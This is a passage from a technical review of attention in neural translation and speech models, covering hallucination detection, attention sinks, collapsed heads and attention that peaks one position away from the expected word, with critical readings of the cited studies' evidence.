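A hallucinated translation is often fluent, but its content is detached from the source. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and enjoying the view. The model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

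*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), which later work cites as Lee and colleagues, reported "signatures" of hallucination in the attention matrix and in the stability of the decoder. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, most of the attention weight is usually on a few irrelevant tokens, such as punctuation and the end token.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, connected hallucination with memorised training examples. They trained ten Transformers on different random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. A pair had a high memorisation value if models trained on it translated it much better than models trained without it. They then adapted a test from the 2018 paper, inserting a common word at the start of the German sentence and counting a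 hallucination if an adequate translation changed almost completely. At least one insertion caused a hallucination for 42 of the 100 most memorised sentences, but for only 2 of 100 random ones.

Attention was also more concentrated for the memorised sentences, with an average entropy of 1.85, against 2.70 for the random sentences. Both sets consist of training sentences, so this is not a comparison of hallucinated and correct translations. An entropy of 1.85 nats corresponds to about six equally weighted tokens, which is not especially narrow. Both averages are above 1, the maximum for a normalised entropy, so Raunak and colleagues did not normalise for sentence length. If the memorised sentences were shorter, that would account for part of the difference.

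Raunak and colleagues' experiments with faulty training data give better evidence about causes. In one, they paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German sentences and added the pairs to the training data, so the German words did not help predict those 21 outputs. The resulting model hallucinated on nine of 21 German sentences it had not seen in training, and eight of those nine outputs exactly copied a training sentence. It translated one sentence about an unpleasant situation as one about a football player's victory, and they found the characteristic hallucination pattern in the attention map for that translation. A model trained without the faulty pairs translated the same sentence properly.

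In another experiment, the training data paired each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 unrelated English sentences. The model's translations of 16 of those German sentences were repetitive and unrelated to the source. Dialogue data resemble a much milder version of this, since one message can have many replies that share few words. Neither fault was obvious from average quality on the ordinary test set, where the two models had BLEU scores of 33.26 and 34.03, against 33.65 for the model trained without faulty pairs.

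A 2019 competition system had the same problem with real data. *Improving the robustness of neural machine translation to social media text*, by Alexandre Berard of Naver Labs Europe, traces the system's hallucinations to poor training corpora, particularly one collected from the web. The team eliminated the hallucinations with three filters. One removed sentences in the wrong language, another removed sentences or pairs with suspicious lengths, and the third used a translation model's attention matrix to find pairs that did not match. Berard describes only their combined effect, so it is unclear how much the attention filter contributed.

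The fault may start in the encoder rather than in the attention. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) reports that hallucination often occurs with a deficient encoder. If the encoder states contain little usable information about the source, no distribution of attention weights over them can recover what is missing.

### A hallucination detector built on attention

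Guerreiro and colleagues built a detector that needs neither a reference translation nor labelled hallucinations. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving weight. The detector works as follows:

1. Average the cross-attention heads in the last decoder layer to get one row of weights per output token.
2. Average those rows to get the share of attention that each source token received over the whole translation.
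3. Calculate how much weight would have to move to make this average row uniform. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.
4. If the result is above a threshold that only 0.1% of good translations exceed, use it, after rescaling, as the anomaly score.
5. Otherwise, compare the average row with the average rows of up to 1,000 good translations of similar length. In this comparison, moving weight further along the sentence costs more. The anomaly score is the mean of the four smallest distances.
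6. Flag the translation if its anomaly score is above a chosen limit.

The good translations come from a set of 250,000 with the highest scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

Averaging the rows in step 2 spreads out a sharp peak that moves from word to word but leaves a peak sharp if it stays on the same word, which makes the detector sensitive specifically to narrow attention. For the example matrices in the previous section, the distance in step 3 is 0.15 for the correct matrix, 0.60 for the narrow one, 0.15 for the shifted one and 0 for the constant scorer. Step 3 would therefore miss the shifted and constant-scorer faults.

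Step 5 can detect some other patterns, but it is not a good test for adjacent-peak attention. A shift moves nearly every peak to a position where another peak was, so the average row changes only at the ends. With the correct matrix as the only reference, the distance is 0.75 for both the narrow and the shifted matrix. In a 20-word sentence with equally sharp rows, it would be about 4 for a peak that stays in the middle but only about 0.8 for a shift of one position.

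Guerreiro and colleagues tested the detector on 3,415 German-to-English translations that people had annotated for *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022). Of these, 118 were fully detached from the source, 90 were strongly detached, and 86 were oscillatory, meaning that they wrongly repeated words or phrases. The next table shows each method's false-alarm rate, in per cent, when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the hallucinations. Random scores would give a false-alarm rate of 90%.

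| Method | All types | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of source tokens with little attention | 72.8 | 8.5 | 76.7 | 81.2 |
| Model's probability for its own output | 59.0 | 4.6 | 65.4 | 73.0 |
| Distance from uniform attention (step 3) | 72.2 | 3.3 | 88.3 | 78.8 |
| Distance from good translations (step 5) | 48.2 | 36.6 | 64.0 | 40.0 |
| Full detector | 47.6 | 3.6 | 64.6 | 41.4 |
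| LaBSE, a separate sentence-similarity model | 26.9 | 0.5 | 28.9 | 50.3 |

One method, introduced by Berard's team in 2019, counts the source tokens that receive less than 0.2 total attention over the whole output. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, the best detector was the model's probability for its own output, which doesn't require attention weights.

Concentrated attention is a good sign that a translation is completely detached from the source sentence, with a false-alarm rate of only 3.3%. It is much weaker evidence of strong but incomplete detachment, for which the false-alarm rate at the same setting is 88.3%, hardly better than chance. It does somewhat better at ranking these translations overall, scoring a strongly detached hallucination higher than another translation about 72% of the time.

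Even the full detector would be hard to use as an automatic filter for all hallucinations. To catch 90% of the 294 hallucinations in this dataset (about 265), it would also flag almost 1,500 other translations, so about 15% of its flags would be correct. Hallucinations are also much more common in this dataset than in ordinary output, because its creators selected translations that existing detectors had flagged. If one translation in a thousand were hallucinated, the same detection and false-positive rates would give about one correct flag in 530.

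The detector misses translations in which the model copies the German source instead of translating it, because the attention map is mostly diagonal and looks normal. It also misses mild repetition, as in "unmistakable in design and design". More than 90% of the oscillatory translations it missed were mild by the researchers' own test. A translation can have serious errors even when the attention pattern is normal, since a model can attend to the right word and still produce the wrong one.

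Guerreiro and colleagues compared their optimal-transport detector with ALTI+, which estimates how much the source and the earlier output words contribute to each prediction. ALTI+ did slightly better on fully detached hallucinations, with a false alarm rate of 2.2%, but worse overall, with a rate of 66.3%. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) also uses estimated contributions instead of raw attention weights. The main tests of the optimal-transport detector used a Transformer with about 77 million parameters. Guerreiro and colleagues found similar trends for Romanian and Nepali to English, but did not test translation models built on large pretrained language models.

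### Narrow peaks in speech recognition

Narrow attention is harder to judge in speech recognition because each spoken word covers many input positions. A recogniser receives audio as frames, often one every 10 milliseconds, so attention to a few frames might look as if the model were missing most of the word.

Palaskar and Metze (2018), in *Acoustic-to-Word Recognition with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, trained a recurrent model on 300 hours of telephone conversations to transcribe speech directly into whole words. Its word error rate was 22.4% on the main test set, compared with 26.8% for an earlier model of the same type and vocabulary. To study attention, they trained another model on a subset of the recordings with annotated word times. In the example they plotted, attention for most words was concentrated on a few audio frames, usually near the end of the word.

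They suggest that the encoder state at such a frame represents the whole word. This is plausible because their encoder, like that of Bahdanau and colleagues, reads the input in both directions. To check, they looked for the nearest neighbours of these states. The neighbours of a state for "see" were all other instances of "see", but most neighbours of a state for "did" were other words, such as "just" and "tell", so one state doesn't always identify a word well.

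The peaks also move forward from word to word, so this is not narrow word attention as defined earlier. The model's location-aware attention encourages this movement by taking the previous attention distribution as an extra input, which helps the model find the next position to attend to. Palaskar and Metze think that location-aware attention also pushes the peaks towards the ends of words.

They compared peak positions with the annotated word times only in the 39% of utterances that the model had transcribed without error. The average difference was close to 0 frames, with a standard deviation of 2.0 to 3.7 frames excluding the last word of each utterance and about 10 frames including it. These results show that narrow attention is compatible with perfect recognition, but they do not show how attention behaves when recognition fails.

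### Why one speech model needed both sharper and smoother attention

In earlier work on recognising phonemes, Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues tried to make attention both narrower and wider (*Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition*, 2015).

Attention needs to be sharper for long recordings, because softmax gives every frame some weight and the weights of thousands of irrelevant frames add up. If the correct frame scores 5 higher than all the others, its weight is 0.60 with 100 frames but only 0.13 with 1,000. Doubling every score before the softmax raises the 0.13 to 0.96. Chorowski and colleagues tried this kind of rescaling, as well as keeping only the highest-scoring frames and limiting attention to a window around its previous position.

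On short recordings, sharpening made recognition worse. The researchers suspected that the model benefits from combining several good frames, while softmax tends to select one. So they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a sigmoid, which levels off for high scores. If two useful frames score 3 and 5, softmax gives the higher-scoring frame 7.4 times as much weight as the other, while the sigmoid version gives it 1.04 times as much.

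The phoneme error rate on the test set was 18.7% for the original model, 18.0% with location-aware attention, and 17.6% with both location-aware attention and smoothing. On the development set, the rates were 15.9%, 16.1% and 15.8%. The test set had only 24 speakers, so these differences are weak evidence that smoother attention is better in general.

The failures on long recordings are clearer. The researchers joined test recordings together and forced the models to produce the correct phonemes, to observe the attention alone. The original model aligned about the first 40 phonemes, then its attention jumped to the end of the recording and cycled through the last 10. The model had apparently learned to track its position only up to the lengths in its training data. Its attention therefore stayed in a small region while it was producing phonemes from other parts of the recording. When the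 model chose the phonemes itself, it could not transcribe long recordings.

On very long recordings, the location-aware model instead stopped selecting any particular frames, as one would expect if irrelevant frames together outweighed the correct one. Sharpening fixed much of this, and with a wide attention window the model's error rate on long recordings was about 20%. Chorowski and colleagues found that the best window width depends on the length of the input, and that the original model's main problem was failing to track its position in the recording.

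### Can attention show where words begin and end?

If attention followed each spoken word from beginning to end, researchers could use it to divide speech into words. Boito and colleagues had some success doing this with words as the input and phoneme sequences as the output. *On the Difficulty of Segmenting Words with Attention* (Sanabria, Tang and Goldwater, 2021) tested whether the method also works in the opposite direction, which speech recognition requires.

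The researchers made the task easy in several ways. The input and output were in the same language, the model received the correct previous words, and the main evaluation used the training data. To convert attention into word boundaries, they divided the input into one continuous segment per word and chose the division that captured the most attention weight. The table gives F-scores for these boundaries on Mboshi, with about 4.5 hours of speech, and on English, with 257 hours.

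| Input and output | Mboshi | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words to phones | 93.5 | – |
| Phones to words | 58.0 | 44.0 |
| Phone labels repeated for each frame, to words | 57.6 | 42.6 |
| Speech to words | 13.4 | 21.2 |
| Best method without transcriptions | 20.6 | 24.8 |

Reversing the direction, so that the model output words instead of phones (the units of sound in the transcriptions), lowered the Mboshi score from 93.5 to 58.0, even though the words and phones were the same. When the model outputs phones, each phone has its own attention row, and the row's peak assigns the phone to a word. When it outputs words, there is only one row per word, which can peak on a single phone and leave the others unassigned.

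A peak can help a model recognise a word without helping to locate the word's boundaries. For example, if all the attention for one word is on frame 30 and all the attention for the next is on frame 70, a boundary anywhere between those frames captures the same total weight, so there are 40 equally good choices.

Repeating each phone label for as many frames as the phone lasted hardly changed the scores, but replacing the labels with real speech lowered them sharply. The input's length is therefore not the main difficulty, and Sanabria and colleagues infer that the models learned little about how the same phone varies in real speech. More data helped, but the English speech model still did worse than methods that used no transcriptions. Increasing its encoder from one layer to five did not improve its score.

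These results seem to conflict with those of Palaskar and Metze, who found peaks close to the annotated times. Sanabria and colleagues object that an average frame error near 0 is misleading, because early and late peaks cancel out. In Palaskar and Metze's example calculation, the errors are 0, +3, −1, +2 and −8 frames, which average −0.8 even though their average size is 2.8. The objection doesn't apply to the standard deviations, which were also fairly small. The studies also used different attention mechanisms, and only Palaskar and Metze restricted the comparison to perfect transcriptions. Their peaks may well have been near word ends, but that would not make the method reliable for other models or for speech that a model recognises badly.

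Sanabria and colleagues trained every model until its prediction error on the training data reached zero, so the speech models could predict all the training words without attention that marked where each word began and ended. Some of that success was probably memorisation, so it does not show that the models would recognise new speech equally well.

### When narrow attention means lost input

Narrow attention loses input when the few encoder states with high weights lack information the output needs. The risk is greatest in translation and transcription, where successive output words need different parts of a long input. A peak that stays on a full stop through a 30-word translation is a good reason to suspect a hallucination, especially if the model also gave its output a low probability. A peak on a few frames of each spoken word is much less worrying if it keeps moving forward, because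 the encoder can gather information from the rest of the word into the states at those frames.

A fixed peak can be harmless when the input is short or the output needs only the input's general meaning. It gives the decoder little advantage over the early translation systems without attention, which did much worse on long sentences. Dialogue may need less detail from the input, so a nearly constant context vector is not enough to show that a dialogue model is faulty. Replies that stayed the same when the message changed would be more worrying.

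## Attention that rests on an uninformative token

In a hallucinated translation, most of the attention is often on the end token or a punctuation mark. This also happens at single words in good translations, where it seems useful. The token's value vector is close to zero, so a decoder that attends to it gets very little information from the source and relies on the words it has already generated.

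### Alignment errors in a German–English model

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained a Transformer with six layers and four cross-attention heads per layer on 1.9 million German–English sentence pairs. They averaged the heads in each layer, linked each output word to the source token with the largest weight, and compared these links with human alignments for 508 sentence pairs. They sorted the errors into five categories:

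1. A function word or content word links to the end token or the final punctuation mark.
2. A word with no direct translation links to one of those two tokens.
3. The last pieces of a split word link to one of those two tokens.
4. A function word links to the next content word, which is a form of adjacent-peak attention.
5. A word links to some other wrong source token.

Links to the end token or final punctuation (categories 1 to 3) made up 60.6% of all errors in the layer with the best alignments. Scoring attention against the word the decoder has just read, instead of the word it is about to produce, lowered the share to 38.7%.

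Some kinds of word attend to these two tokens much more than others. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that 49.1% of adpositions, such as "by" and "for", gave them more than half their attention, compared with 33.9% of particles, 24% of nouns, 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numerals. They conclude that function words are more prone to this, but the rates for determiners (9.4%) and auxiliaries (4.5%), which are also function words, were lower than those for nouns and verbs. How well the preceding output predicts a word may matter more than its grammatical class.

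To measure that dependence, they added a little random noise to either the source words or the output words so far, and recorded how much the probability of the next word varied. In their example sentence, "gentlemen" depended largely on the earlier output, especially "ladies", and "by" depended on "begin". The model produced the name "Burtone" in three pieces. The first depended almost entirely on the source, while the later two also depended on the pieces before them. The words that depended most on earlier output also had large attention weights on the end token or final punctuation. This part of the analysis shows only one sentence in detail, so it is more an illustration of the explanation than a test of it.

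### How a large weight can add almost nothing

Each decoder layer combines the source with the output so far in these steps:

1. The decoder state at the current position carries information about the words already written.
2. Cross-attention computes a weighted sum of the source tokens' value vectors.
3. The layer multiplies this sum by a further matrix and adds the result to the decoder state. The running total that passes from layer to layer in this way is the residual stream.
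4. The layer rescales the total and passes it on.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured the length, or norm, of each value vector and found that the end token's was almost zero in every head. When most of the attention weight goes to that token, step 3 adds very little to the decoder state. The decoder then predicts the next word mainly from the words it has already generated.

In this invented example, one head divides its attention between the end token and an ordinary source word.

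| Source token | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End token | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Ordinary word | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

The ordinary word contributes more than twice as much as the end token, although it has one ninth of the weight. If the two vectors point in the same direction, their weighted sum has a length of 0.145. Swapping the weights would make the sum about six times as long, at 0.905. If the decoder state has a length of 2, attention would add about 7% of that length with the original weights and 45% with the swapped weights.

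The head could not get the same effect by giving every word a low weight, because softmax makes the weights sum to one. The remaining weight has to go to a token that has little effect on the output.

The token that takes this role varies between training runs. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model from five random starting points, and each time either the end token or the final punctuation mark ended up with a value vector near zero in the head with the best alignments. In the fifth model it was the punctuation mark, so a filter that removes only the end token from attention maps would have missed the pattern. The variation also suggests that a token takes this role because it appears in nearly every sentence, and that its meaning matters little.

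The encoder states of these two tokens also had negative cosine similarity to those of all other tokens, so they pointed in broadly opposite directions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conjecture that these states hold minimal information about the source. The similarity scores are weak evidence for this, since a state can point in an unusual direction and still contain information. But an unusual direction would make the tokens easy for the decoder to find.

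### Correcting the weights for vector length

A better measure of each token's contribution multiplies its weight by the length of its vector, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed. They rewrite the output of one attention head as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at source position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the matrix from step 3. Norm-weighted attention is the length of one term of this sum, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. To combine heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add the heads' vectors for each source token before measuring the length, so contributions that cancel out do not count toward it.

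Kobayashi and colleagues first applied this to BERT, an encoder-only language model that gives large weights to a separator token, [SEP]. Other researchers had suggested that attending to [SEP] was a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. The results supported this, as [SEP] contributed little despite its weight. The larger its weight in a head, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06.

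The translation experiments used German–English Transformers trained from five random starting points. The table gives the alignment error rate (AER), in per cent, for the best layer under each method. It includes a simpler correction by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who set the weights on the end token and final punctuation to zero before finding the peak.

| Method | Scored against the next output word | Scored against the word just read |
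| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Weights without the end token and final punctuation | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| fast-align | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Both corrections help, and the cruder one helps slightly more. Links to the two tokens made up about 60% of the errors, but removing the tokens lowered the AER for the next output word by only about 18%. So for most of the output words linked to those tokens, the next-highest weight was probably not on a correct source word either. Some of these output words have no direct translation, so they may have had no correct source word. This fits the idea that the decoder was not using attention to select a source word at those steps.

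Vector length is also an imperfect guide to importance because it ignores direction. Two source words can have long vectors that cancel each other out, yet both still score highly. Length is an unreliable way to choose a layer, too. When Kobayashi and colleagues scored the layer with the highest average norm, its alignment error rate (AER) was 25.0 against the word the decoder had just read, but 83.0 against the next output word.

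### Attention sinks in language models

An attention sink is a position that receives a lot of attention weight but contributes little information. Decoder-only language models usually have one at the first token. Every later token can attend to it, whereas the mask hides later positions from earlier tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists several studies that found unusually small value vectors at sinks in models including BERT, Llama and OLMo.

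A token's identity, as well as its position, can make it an attention sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that when one token of a text was replaced with an end-of-sequence token, the new token became the strongest sink in 88–95% of cases under ordinary attention. Identity seems to matter in translation too. In NLLB-200, the end token takes most of the cross-attention, while Mutisya and Mugane found that language tags take only about 2%. Both tokens appear in every sentence, so availability alone can't explain why the end token is the sink.

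Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, describe a sink as an implicit gate, which controls how much of a head's output gets through. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, its term drops out of the weighted sum, leaving

$$O \approx (1 - A_{\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{A}_j v_j, \qquad \tilde{A}_j = \frac{A_j}{1 - A_{\text{sink}}}$$

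The weights $\tilde{A}_j$ are the attention weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. They determine what the head reads from those tokens, and the gate, $1 - A_{\text{sink}}$, scales the result. Each head has its own gate at each step. The gate falls to 0.1, as in the example above, when the sink's score is about 2.2 higher than the combined score of the other tokens (the logarithm of their summed exponentials).

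If this account is right, a model with another way to do nothing should need the sink less. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator provides such a way, because it acts like an extra token with a score of 0 and no value vector. The survey reports that this change cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a result about a task in which a model should act only when a trigger appears. To bring its error towards zero, a single softmax layer must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token wherever there is no trigger. A layer whose attention weights don't have to sum to one can solve the task without a sink.

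The training objective also affects how much attention the first token receives. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares small models trained to predict every token with models trained to predict only a final answer. Average attention on the first token was 31.6% in the first group and 4.9% in the second, but recall was almost the same (32.0% and 33.3%). Retrieving the answer therefore did not require a large sink in these models. This is compatible with the gate account, since a model trained on one position has far fewer steps at which a head must contribute little to the output.

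Fu and colleagues also tested whether the first token's value vector matters by setting it to zero in two Qwen3 models. Doing this only in heads that gave the token more than 75% of their attention left the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on nine benchmarks essentially unchanged, at 70.38 against 70.36. Doing it in every head lowered the average to 64.10 and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 75.42 to 50.27. Fu and colleagues call the drop across all heads negligible. The 14-billion-parameter model did lose only about one point, but the description is hard to accept for the 8-billion-parameter model. The first token can therefore carry useful information in some heads even if it is a nearly empty sink in others.

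### Collapsed heads in BLOOM

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, takes a less favourable view of sinks and considers collapsed heads dormant capacity that training could recover. Schallon studied four sizes of BLOOM, a family of multilingual language models, and classed a head as collapsed if it gave more than half its attention to the first position on average. By this criterion, 31–44% of heads had collapsed.

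Schallon gave the collapsed heads new random query, key and value matrices and set their output matrices to zero so that they would not disrupt the model at first. Schallon then trained only those heads and froze everything else. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the number of healthy heads rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. This increase is limited evidence of a successful repair, because "healthy" describes only where a head attends, and a head with new random weights is unlikely to attend mainly to the first position.

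Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, is more informative. Schallon repaired the model once with a specially chosen set of texts and once with C4, a collection of ordinary web text.

| Model | Chosen training texts | C4 texts not used in training | 12 varied prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 16.99 | 32.42 | 21.45 |
| Repaired with chosen texts | 15.10 | 74.11 | 28.76 |
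| Repaired with C4 | – | 29.30 | 29.59 |

Each repaired model improved on text like its training data and got worse on the varied prompts. Schallon attributes this to specialisation, which is plausible, but ordinary further training on a narrow set of texts could produce the same improvements. To separate the two explanations, Schallon would need the perplexity of a model trained on the same texts without new random weights. For such a model, the paper reports only that the training recovered no heads.

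Another of Schallon's experiments makes it less likely that repair caused the improvement. In it, Schallon also reset 18 heads in another group, 14 of them healthy, and perplexity on the training measure fell further, to 12.70, before rising again as the model memorised the texts. If resetting healthy heads helps too, the gain may come from having more parameters to fit to those texts.

Schallon's explanation for the collapse is also doubtful. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between two tokens, with a different slope for each head. Schallon writes that the collapsed heads have the steepest slopes, but the paper's table shows the reverse. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.71 for head 0 and 0.39 for head 15, which is in the group most prone to collapse. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, give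 the same order of slopes and calculate that, with otherwise equal scores, the steepest head gives exactly zero weight to anything about 124 or more tokens away, while the gentlest can reach more than 22,000 tokens.

A simpler explanation is that heads with steep slopes can't reach the first position in a long text, so only heads with gentle slopes can use it as a sink. This would account for which heads collapse without implying that ALiBi damaged them.

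### Broken, or idle by design?

Part of the disagreement comes from treating a head that is idle at one step as if it were always idle. In Llama-2-7B, one head is idle on Wikipedia text, where it attends mostly to the first token, but attends to many tokens on computer code. That head is not broken, even though its attention looks collapsed on Wikipedia text. A head that stays idle on every kind of text is harder to justify keeping, since it uses computation and contributes little.

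Attention weights alone are a poor way to find inactive heads. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of identifying such heads in 14 language models. For each input, they selected heads and set their outputs to zero. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. The length of a head's output vector was the most reliable guide in most models. Measuring attention weight on the first token missed some inactive heads, partly because a head can also be inactive when it spreads its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors.

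These results show that many heads do little on a given input, but not whether the model would be better if those heads did more. Fu and colleagues come closer to testing that. They regard sinks as working gates, but they think it harmful for a model to rely mostly on the same few heads. They trained models of three sizes with three kinds of attention, with and without a penalty for uneven use of heads. The penalty raised the average benchmark score in all nine comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.40 points. The smallest gains could be noise, but the consistency suggests that some idle capacity is wasted. This is better evidence than the BLOOM repair, because each pair of models differed only in the penalty.

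For an individual head, the most useful tests change the sink and observe what happens. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, did this in Transformers that process images. They found two kinds of sink that look the same on an attention map:

| Test | Sink that does nothing | Sink that broadcasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of its value vector | Less than a fifth of normal | Normal |
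| Set its value vector to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Give it an ordinary value vector | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to it | Large change | Large change |

A broadcasting sink sends much the same vector to every position that attends to it. Replacing that vector with the sink vector from another image changed relatively little, so the vector may be more like a fixed adjustment than a summary of the image.

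Removing attention to a do-nothing sink inside a running model could change the translation, because the weight has to go to other tokens. In the earlier example, deleting the end token would raise the ordinary word's weight from 0.1 to 1, so the head would add ten times as much of that word's vector. An analyst can still safely delete the end token from a heat map, since this doesn't affect the model's computation.

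Showing that a head is broken would require evidence that it stays idle across many kinds of text, and that resetting and retraining it improves predictions on varied new text more than the same training without a reset. Schallon's BLOOM study does not meet that standard. The case for idleness by design is stronger in the German–English model, where the value vectors are nearly zero and the weight on them varies with the type of word. However, Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not test how changing those vectors affects the translations. For NLLB-200, Mutisya and Mugane suggest that the end token is a no-op, but they did not measure its value vectors, so it could equally be a broadcasting sink.

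## Attention that peaks next to the expected word

An attention sink is fairly easy to recognise because the peak falls on something like a full stop or the end token. A peak next to the expected word is harder to notice because it falls on an ordinary word and the translation can still be good. In the best-known example, from 2017, Koehn and Knowles found a model whose attention peaked next to the expected word throughout a sentence, and they could not explain why.

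### The German–English model

Koehn and Knowles tested six recurrent translation models that the University of Edinburgh had released. They calculated the match score and the probability mass score for each, using fast-align to align the source words with the words in the model's own translation.

| Translation direction | Match score | Probability mass score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
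| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

German to English is the clear exception. The language pair can't explain it, because the English–German model had a match score of 77.2%. Errors by fast-align are also an unlikely explanation, since it linked the same two languages in both cases. The model also translated well. Koehn and Knowles describe the translation quality as high in both directions, and a German–English model from the same collection had a BLEU score of 34.5, the same as their phrase-based system.

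The model gave the expected words little weight, with a mass score of 16.0%. This can't be inferred from the match score alone, which could have been just as low if the neighbouring word had taken 45% of the weight and left 40% on the expected word. In that case, the mass score would have been about 40%.

The evidence that the peaks were exactly one position away is weaker, because it comes from one plotted sentence and neither score measures how far the peaks were displaced. Koehn and Knowles's phrase "off by one" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a shift of one source word or one decoding step. They called the German–English result an outlier, but they had seen equally large mismatches under other data conditions.

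### Shifts in other models

Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2016) had already noticed the problem in *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation*. In some of their models with convolutional encoders, which compute each encoder state from a fixed window of neighbouring words, attention consistently peaked one word away from the expected word. When a model produced a placeholder for an unknown word, they replaced it with the dictionary translation of the source word with the most attention, so a peak on the neighbour would have inserted the wrong translation. They measured each model's offset on development data and corrected for it, after which the replacement worked well.

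Gehring and colleagues plot shifted attention for an English–German and an English–French model. These models translated about as well as their recurrent counterparts. With two-layer decoders, convolutional encoders of the same depth as those in the plotted models reached BLEU scores of 24.2 and 35.7, compared with 24.1 and 35.3 for recurrent encoders. The scores include the corrected dictionary replacement, so they don't show how much the shift would have lowered them without the correction.

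In *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, Nguyen and Chiang (2017) found that attention in an English–Vietnamese recurrent model peaked one source word to the left of the expected word. For the Vietnamese word "nói" (said), attention peaked on "Telekom" instead of "said". Whenever the system produced an unknown word, it copied the source word with the most attention, so it wrote "But Deutsche" instead of "Deutsche Telekom".

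A user of ordinary tutorial code reports the same pattern in a forum post, *Unexpected attention weights (from translate.ipynb)*. Attention for "components" was mostly on the French "des" instead of "composantes". The user first suspected that the stored weights were misaligned with the words, which remains possible because a labelling error would look the same. The user also found that attention lined up better in shorter sentences.

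A similar pattern appears when decoders attend to the words they have already produced. Miculicich Werlen, Pappas and colleagues (2017) tested such decoders in *Self-Attentive Residual Decoder for Neural Machine Translation*. One of them, the "memory RNN", attends to its own earlier states, and its attention almost always peaked on the state for the previous word. It scored 25.5 BLEU on Spanish-to-English translation, about the same as the model without this attention, which scored 25.4.

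The output here has no aligned word, so this is not adjacent-peak attention as defined earlier. But it suggests one reason why a neighbour can be useful to attend to. A recurrent state summarises what came before it, so the latest state may already contain what the decoder needs from the earlier ones. Consistent with this, a decoder that attended to word embeddings (vectors for individual words, without context) spread its attention more evenly. However, another decoder that used recurrent states attended even further back, so the summary in the latest state can't be the whole explanation.

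### How to tell a source shift from a step shift

The English–Vietnamese example can't distinguish the two shifts, because "Telekom" is both one source word too far left for "nói" and the correct peak for the previous output word. German subordinate clauses are more useful because the verb comes at the end. For example, "weil er das Buch gelesen hat" is word for word "because he the book read has", while a normal English translation is "because he has read the book".

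The next table shows where attention would peak if it were shifted one source word to the left, and where it would peak if it were one output word late.

| Output word | Expected peak | Source shift | Step shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| because | weil | no word to the left | no earlier output word |
| he | er | weil | weil |
| has | hat | gelesen | er |
| read | gelesen | Buch | hat |
| the | das | er | gelesen |
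| book | Buch | das | das |

The two shifts agree on "he" and "book" and differ on "has", "read" and "the". Every offset is −1 with a source shift, while the offsets from "he" to "book" are −1, −4, +1, +2 and −1 with a step shift. A histogram of step-shift offsets would therefore spread out in sentences with a lot of reordering, and a step shift produces peaks next to the expected word only where the two languages have roughly the same word order.

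An analyst can identify the shift by trying both corrections. Moving every peak one source word to the right gets all five words correct for the source shift, but only two for the step shift. Comparing each peak with the expected position for the previous output word gets two correct for the source shift and all five for the step shift.

One word is not enough for this test. If attention ran one output word early instead of late, "has" would peak on "gelesen", just as it does under the source shift. Other words would distinguish the two cases, because "read" would peak on "das" rather than "Buch".

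### Context mixing as a cause of source shifts

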